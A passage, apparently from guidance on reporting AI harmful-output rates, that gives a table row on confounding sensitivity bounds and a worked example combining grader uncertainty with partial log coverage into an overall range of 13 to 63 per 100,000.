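| Assumed confounding | The limit on hidden factors, the reason for it, and the value that would reverse the conclusion | The ranking of the two models holds up to $\Gamma=4$; an experiment suggests at least 8 |

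For a rate of harmful output estimated by replay, the overlap entry should instead describe how closely the simulation matched the live product. If the company ran no experiment, it should state whether it based the limit on confounding on a comparison with recorded variables or on judgement alone.

The uncertainties add to one another, so a company should also report a range that combines them. Suppose uncertainty about the grader widens the logged rate from 25 per 100,000 to a range of 15 to 35. If the log covers 80% of usage, and the rate in the missing 20% is within a factor of five of the logged rate, the overall rate is between 13 and 63 per 100,000. Sampling error alone would give a range of 22 to 28.
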